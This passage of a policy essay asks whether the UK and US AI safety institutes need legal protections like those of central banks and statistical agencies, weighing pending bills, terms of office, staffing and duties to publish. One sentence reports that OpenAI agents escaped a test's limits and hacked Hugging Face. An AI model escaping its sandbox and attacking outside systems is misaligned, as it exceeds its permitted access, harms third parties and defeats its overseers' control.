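The letter was useful to Burnham. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on Saturday, November 28. The letter is dated Sunday, and on Monday he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the senior MPs who question the prime minister. 10 Downing Street said he had asked the institute to publish the letter. He was also announcing that AI would top the agenda for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when he wants members to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

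None of this means that anyone in his office told the directors what to conclude. The letter contains scientific caveats that a speechwriter might have removed. The directors called themselves "highly uncertain", and Burnham included those words when he quoted them. The directors also listed reasons progress might slow, such as shortages of computing power and training data, and AI systems' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. They noted that many of their figures came from the companies' internal estimates.

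Still, a finding that a prime minister wants to publish is weak evidence that the institute could publish one he disliked. The institute may now face pressure to exaggerate the danger. Burnham has made its warning the basis of his diplomacy, and its staff are to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. If their tests in 2027 suggested that self-improvement was further off than they had thought, they would have to tell him shortly before he hosted a summit on it.

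### Whether the institute is still fit for purpose

A month before the letter, The House, a magazine about Parliament, published Taylor's (2026) article *The UK's AI Security Institute*. Taylor asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She wrote that it kept Britain in touch with the United States and China as they developed more powerful agents, but was on "a delicate path".

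The obvious reason for doubt is that the institute has no regulatory power. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On September 4 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether companies had to report such incidents and whether their voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She requested a reply within two weeks (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Stuart Harvey, the head of the data company Datactic, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country.

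The directors' own letter gives a stronger reason for doubt. The institute was set up to test models before public release. If the most dangerous period begins when a company starts using a new model internally, a test shortly before release may come months too late, and the institute has no right to ask for an earlier one.

The government has responded by giving the institute money and a bigger role. Burnham has created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and asked companies to be transparent and to work with it on standards. His four proposed "guardrails" for an international agreement include independent experts who can check whether developers are managing risks.

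There is also a practical case for an institute without powers, because companies may show more to a tester that helps them fix weaknesses than to a regulator that could punish them for those weaknesses. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the New York Times that companies strengthen their systems with his team's help. This is a good defense of the testing the institute already does, but it does not apply to a company that declines to share a model it uses only in-house. Ministers have considered establishing the institute in law, but Parliament has not passed a law to do so.

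### Survival under friendly governments

All three governments supported the institute. Sunak created it and was still defending it in spring 2026, when he told the New York Times that companies could not "be left to mark their own homework". Starmer made its chief technology officer his AI adviser, and Burnham promised it £120 million. With this support, the institute would probably have survived even if it had replaced most of its staff every year.

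The institute's survival through two handovers is weak evidence that a stable staff protects it, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a friendly government keeps an institute 99 percent of the time if its staff is stable and 95 percent of the time if its staff changes quickly. Someone who starts out undecided about whether staff stability makes this difference should multiply the odds by (0.99 ÷ 0.95)², or about 1.09, after the institute survives two handovers. That raises the probability from 50 to 52 percent. Now suppose a hostile government would keep the institute 30 percent of the time with a stable staff and 10 percent of the time without one. Surviving a single hostile government would triple the odds and raise the probability from 50 to 75 percent.

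The closure of DSIT suggests what a hostile prime minister could do. The department had permanent career staff and, in Verdict's judgment, was working well, but Burnham closed it on his first day without needing an act of Parliament. Most of its people and projects presumably continued under other ministers because he wanted the work done. He could have left the institute out of the new arrangements in the same decision.

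The reorganization is also the only change that one of the institute's leaders, Hogarth, publicly opposed. It went ahead anyway, and there has been no public sign of mass resignations. If he was right that staff leave after such upheavals, they would leave in 2027, when the institute is supposed to be helping the prime minister prepare for the G20 summit.

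## Whether central bank protections would work for AI safety institutes

Burnham could move the UK institute in a day because no act of Parliament mentions it, and the commerce secretary has similar freedom over the US center. Politicians in both countries have proposed giving the institutes a basis in law. The American bills, which are far enough along to examine clause by clause, would protect the center's existence much better than the job of the person running it.

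### Two texts for the US center

Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored the House version of a 2024 bill to write the AI Safety Institute into law. It did not pass, and he soon announced that he would try again, as Baksh reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST* (2025). He argued for continuity at a hearing in January 2026, saying it was unhealthy for every administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that Congress should put the center into law, though he wanted it to focus on technical standards.

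H.R. 9363 is the more advanced text. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for the June vote, would require the commerce secretary to set up the center inside NIST and appoint a suitably experienced director within three months of the bill becoming law. It sets no term of office and no limit on dismissal, so the secretary could still remove a director after four days.

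The bill is stronger on the center's work. It lists duties the director "shall" carry out, including evaluating systems from both American developers and foreign adversaries. A secretary who had the center test only Chinese models would be breaking the law. The committee also adopted an amendment from George Whitesides, a Democrat, that directs the center to assess trends in AI systems doing AI research on their own, according to the House Science Committee's list of amendments. The director could take part in any White House process on AI policy and send recommendations directly to the National Security Council.

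The clause on publication is much weaker. The director "may" publish an evaluation, and information that a company has supplied stays secret unless the company consents. It is unclear whether this covers the results of the center's own tests on a model the company lent it, and a company with an embarrassing result would have good reason to argue that it does.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June discussion draft from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, comes closer than H.R. 9363 to the Fed's financial independence. Its center would license private auditors of AI companies, and the director could charge fees to the auditors and the largest developers, then spend the money without a further vote in Congress. The fees would, however, come from companies the center helps to oversee. The draft also lets state attorneys general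 receive the safety incident reports that developers would have to send to the center, which would make it harder for a federal official to suppress one.

| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act draft | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term of the head | None | None | 4 years as chair, 14 as governor |
| Limit on removal | None | None | For cause, as governor |
| Staff | Up to 15 experts at special pay rates, with no extra job security | No cap on such experts, and no extra job security | Board sets pay, and the president cannot dismiss staff directly |
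| Money | $20 million a year authorized | $100 million a year authorized, plus fees | Its own income |
| Publication | Optional for evaluations | Periodic summaries of audit findings | Report to Congress twice a year |
| Expiry | After 5 years | After 3 years | None |

The special pay rates could matter a good deal. They are capped at the vice president's official salary, about $290,000, while the center's best-paid technical post pays $197,200. Up to 15 experts could receive them, which would be half the technical staff if the center has around 30. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte proposed removing the limit of 15 but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

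The expiry dates would partly undo these protections, because a president who disliked the law could wait for it to end. If Congress had passed both texts in December 2026, the Great American provisions would lapse in December 2029, about eleven months after the next president takes office, and H.R. 9363 would lapse in December 2031. The center might continue after that, but on the same legal basis as now.

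### Where the proposals stand

The House had not voted on H.R. 9363 by September 17, according to Saxena (2026). Obernolte and Trahan had split their draft into 11 bills to avoid sending it through as many as eight committees, and Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. Any bill that has not passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again.

Democrats won both chambers in November. Trahan has since been rewriting the FRONTIER Act, the part of the package that covers the most capable models, and may proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).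 The strongest power would therefore go to a politician whom the president can dismiss.

Other proposals are less complete or less protective:

- The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act, from February 2026, would also put the center into law. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* mentions wider authority to hire technical experts but no term for the director.
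- H.R. 8516, as BillSponsor reproduces it, would create the center "subject to the availability of appropriations", so Congress could undo it by not paying for it.
- Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer promised civil penalties and emergency powers over dangerous models on November 19, in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They have yet to publish the bill itself.
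- Senator Maria Cantwell, who may chair the Senate Commerce Committee next year, wants NIST to set safety standards and government testers to check models continuously, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said a planned AI bill would turn the country's AI safety institute into an arm's-length body, a public organization that ministers fund but do not run day to day. The government does not seem to have published the bill, so there are no provisions on terms of office, dismissal, staffing or funding to assess.

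The Office for Budget Responsibility is a usable model in British law. It forecasts the public finances and, like the institute, has no power to give orders. A 2011 act gives its chair a five-year term. The chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss the chair, and the office must publish at least two forecasts a year. The act also gives the office a right to the government information it needs. An equivalent right for the institute would have to bind private companies, most of them American.

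### Whether a removal clause would hold in court

If Congress restricted the dismissal of the center's director, courts might strike the restriction down. The Supreme Court let Trump fire Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission despite a similar restriction, and the Fed's exemption is based on a history that the center, founded in 2023, does not have.

The director ranks lower than a commissioner. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of lower officers whom a department head appoints. A clause protecting the director from dismissal by the commerce secretary might survive on that basis, at least while the director only tests and advises. Licensing auditors, as the Great American draft proposes, would make the director look more like the officials the president must be able to fire. The more power Congress gives the center,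 the less it may be able to protect the director. An independent AI safety agency with binding powers, which Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed, would face the same problem to a greater degree.

### The temptation to interfere

The argument for central bank independence has three premises: politicians are tempted to abandon the task, insulation keeps that temptation from affecting decisions, and the public can still hold the insulated officials to account. The argument applies to an AI safety institute only if all three are true of it.

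Ministers have reasons to interfere with AI testing, but the pressure is not always in the same direction. Binder found that governments nearly always press central banks for looser policy. In Washington, the apparent pressure on AI testers has been to say less in public, while in London, where Burnham relies on the institute's warning, the risk is exaggeration. The economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985 that a government could correct its own bias by appointing a governor who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Choosing a director for an AI safety institute is less simple, because an unusually alarmed one would offset the American bias but worsen the British one.

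Some changes of direction are also legitimate. A government that promises stable prices and then causes inflation has broken its word, whereas Kyle openly dropped bias from the institute's scope. A director who continued the bias research against an elected government's wishes would be hard to defend. This premise therefore supports protecting an institute's conclusions much more than its choice of what to study.

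### Insulation without power

The Fed's committee can set the interest rate without White House approval, but a finding by the US center has no effect until someone else acts on it. Transformer, citing Politico, reports that when the administration first debated Anthropic's Mythos, none of the seven officials who weighed in came from the center. A fixed term would have kept Fall in his job, but it would not have given him a say in that debate.

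Distance from ministers could even reduce the influence of a body without powers. Transformer credits the UK institute with more influence across government than the center has, and mentions its partnership with the National Cyber Security Centre. Such links depend on ministers wanting to work closely with the institute, and they might stop asking for its advice if they could not control it.

Insulating the center would also leave other ways to apply pressure. A president who could not fire the director could give the classified testing to the National Security Agency, or let companies know that they would gain nothing by cooperating with the center. McCallum's objection to central bank independence, that delegation only moves the problem, is much stronger here than for a bank that controls its own policy instrument and income. Companies can also withdraw on their own. A legal right of access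 would remedy that, but H.R. 9363 keeps the agreements voluntary.

### Accountability without a target

If British inflation moves more than one percentage point from its 2 percent target, the governor of the Bank of England must write the chancellor an open letter explaining why. An AI safety institute could not be held to a similar rule, because it has no agreed numerical target.

Its failures would also surface slowly. Suppose an institute tests 20 models a year, misses a real danger in one test out of ten, and one miss in 20 leads to an incident that the public can trace back to the test. These numbers are invented, but they give

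20 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.1 traceable failures a year,

or one a decade. A director serving eight years would have about a 45 percent chance of leaving with a clean record while having missed 16 dangerous models. Unnecessary alarms would be harder still to count, since a company that delays a safe model seldom learns that it was safe all along.

One can judge such a body by its methods instead. It can publish its test protocols, let another institute repeat the tests, and compare its predictions with what happens after release. H.R. 9363 would require a yearly report that includes the center's goals and the measures it uses to judge its own work, but the commerce secretary would send it to Congress. In the Great American draft, the director sends the report, which would make it somewhat harder to soften. The third premise holds for an institute only if it publishes its methods and results.

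Statistical agencies have the same kind of accountability. Economists judge the Bureau of Labor Statistics by its published methods and revisions, and no one sets a target for the unemployment rate it reports. The bureau is probably a closer comparison for an AI safety institute than the Fed is.

### The labor statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the bureau reported that the American economy had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it revised its May and June figures down by a total of 258,000. Trump called the figures rigged and fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Senate had confirmed her in January 2024 to a four-year term.

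McEntarfer's term gave her no legal protection, because the statute has the commissioner serve four years "unless sooner removed". The term had protected commissioners by custom, as long as presidents chose to observe it. William Beach, whom Trump appointed in 2019, finished his term under Biden in 2023. The fixed term at least made it obvious that McEntarfer had left more than two years early.

Her deputy, William Wiatrowski, a career official, became acting commissioner, and the bureau's next jobs report was worse for the president. It put August's gain at 22,000 and revised June's to a loss of 13,000, the first monthly fall since 2020. Four days later the bureau estimated that employers had added 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March 2025 than it had first reported. This is good evidence that career staff can keep reporting honestly after a political dismissal. The commissioner does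 not compile the monthly estimate and normally sees it only after the staff have finished, so firing her could not change the numbers directly.

However, rules, financial markets and the Senate all helped the staff. A 1985 White House directive makes agencies announce the release dates of major economic indicators in advance, and a 2018 law requires statistical agencies to publish relevant and timely figures. Traders notice if the jobs report does not appear at 8:30 on the scheduled morning. Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer, the economist E.J. Antoni, had suggested suspending the monthly report. The White House withdrew his nomination in September after Republican senators showed little enthusiasm for it, and in January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau's own staff.

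Career staff could not make up for a lack of funding. Earlier in 2025, the bureau had stopped collecting prices in three cities to save resources. It did not survey households during the government shutdown that autumn, so the United States has no official unemployment rate for October 2025, the first gap since the series began in 1948.

The US center also retained evaluators after its leaders changed. But it stopped publishing their reports, because no law required it to and it had no schedule for them that would have made a missing report obvious.

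### What each protection would have changed

The table applies each of the two protections separately to events at both institutes. "Permanent staff" means secure career posts instead of time-limited ones.

| Event | Fixed term with removal for cause | Permanent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of layoffs at NIST, early 2025 | No effect | Would have removed most of the threat |
| New US name and mission, June 2025 | No effect | No effect |
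| Burns's removal, April 2026 | Would probably have prevented it, if he had taken office | No effect |
| Deletion of the testing announcement, May 2026 | No effect | No effect |
| Halt in US publication, June 2026 | Would have helped only with a right to publish | No effect |
| Fall's departure, July 2026 | Would have prevented it only if the department pushed him out | No effect |
| Bias dropped from UK scope, February 2025 | No effect | No effect |
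| Closure of the UK's technology department, July 2026 | No effect | No effect |

Having worked at Anthropic is not misconduct, so Burns would have had a good case against dismissal under a for-cause rule. But a department that cannot easily dismiss a director will vet candidates more carefully. It might have learned about Burns's job at Anthropic beforehand and chosen somebody else, in which case the center would have had more stable leadership but would have lost the chance to have Burns as director.

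Permanent posts would have mattered most in early 2025, when nearly all the institute's staff were on probation. Even career protection has since weakened. A rule that the Office of Personnel Management finished in February 2026 lets the president move officials whose jobs influence policy into a category without the usual right to appeal a dismissal. The rule's effect on the center's scientists would depend on whether the White House classed their work as policy.

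A director with a secure term but no authority over publication would have kept the job and obeyed the order not to publish. If the director had refused, the secretary could have called the refusal insubordination, which may well count as cause for removal. Under H.R. 9363, the director would decide what to publish but could be fired for that decision. A director would have needed both a secure term and authority over publication to publish against the White House's wishes. Career staff could not have published in the director's place.

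A duty to publish would do more than either protection, and it would not depend on the director's courage. A law could require a summary of every evaluation within, say, 60 days of a model's release, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. The center could easily use that exception to withhold most reports, but if it had to announce each use, outsiders could at least count the missing ones.

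### Tenure in a field that changes quickly

Some people who want a stronger center do not want a long-serving staff. At the July hearing, Kratsios said he wanted the center to attract talented people for "tours of duty", FedScoop reported. Short terms may attract researchers who would accept government pay for two years but not for twenty.

Skills also go out of date quickly. The UK institute measured two rates of growth in the length of cyber task that AI can complete alone. Even at the slower rate, a doubling every eight months, the length grows 64-fold over a four-year term and about 4,000-fold over eight years. A director appointed in November 2023 for eight years, the term of a Bank of England governor, would serve until 2031 with expertise from a time when testing mainly involved chatbots answering questions. A protected director who had fallen behind would be hard to remove, since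 being out of date is not misconduct.

This is a strong argument against an eight-year term for the director, but a weaker one against fixed terms in general. A director mostly chooses people, defends their findings and decides what to release, and those abilities last longer than knowledge of a particular model. A single five-year term would be longer than a presidential term but shorter than a decade. The rules on removal for cause can also cover inability to do the job, as the Bank of England's do.

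Staff continuity does not require everyone to stay. If an institute has 30 evaluators who stay two years on average, so that half leave each year, about two of the original 30 remain after four years. If ten of them instead held permanent posts and left at 5 percent a year, while the other 20 kept rotating, about nine would remain, eight of them from the permanent ten. Those eight would know what each company had supplied and why earlier tests had failed, and the newcomers would bring current methods from industry.

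The difficulty is keeping the ten permanent staff up to date. AI evaluators could cling to old tests, as the Bank of England's staff clung to their forecasting system. Regular leave to work in a university or company would help, but it would create more conflicts of interest. The US center avoids this problem for now because it uses limited appointments, and neither of Obernolte's texts would require it to offer a permanent post.
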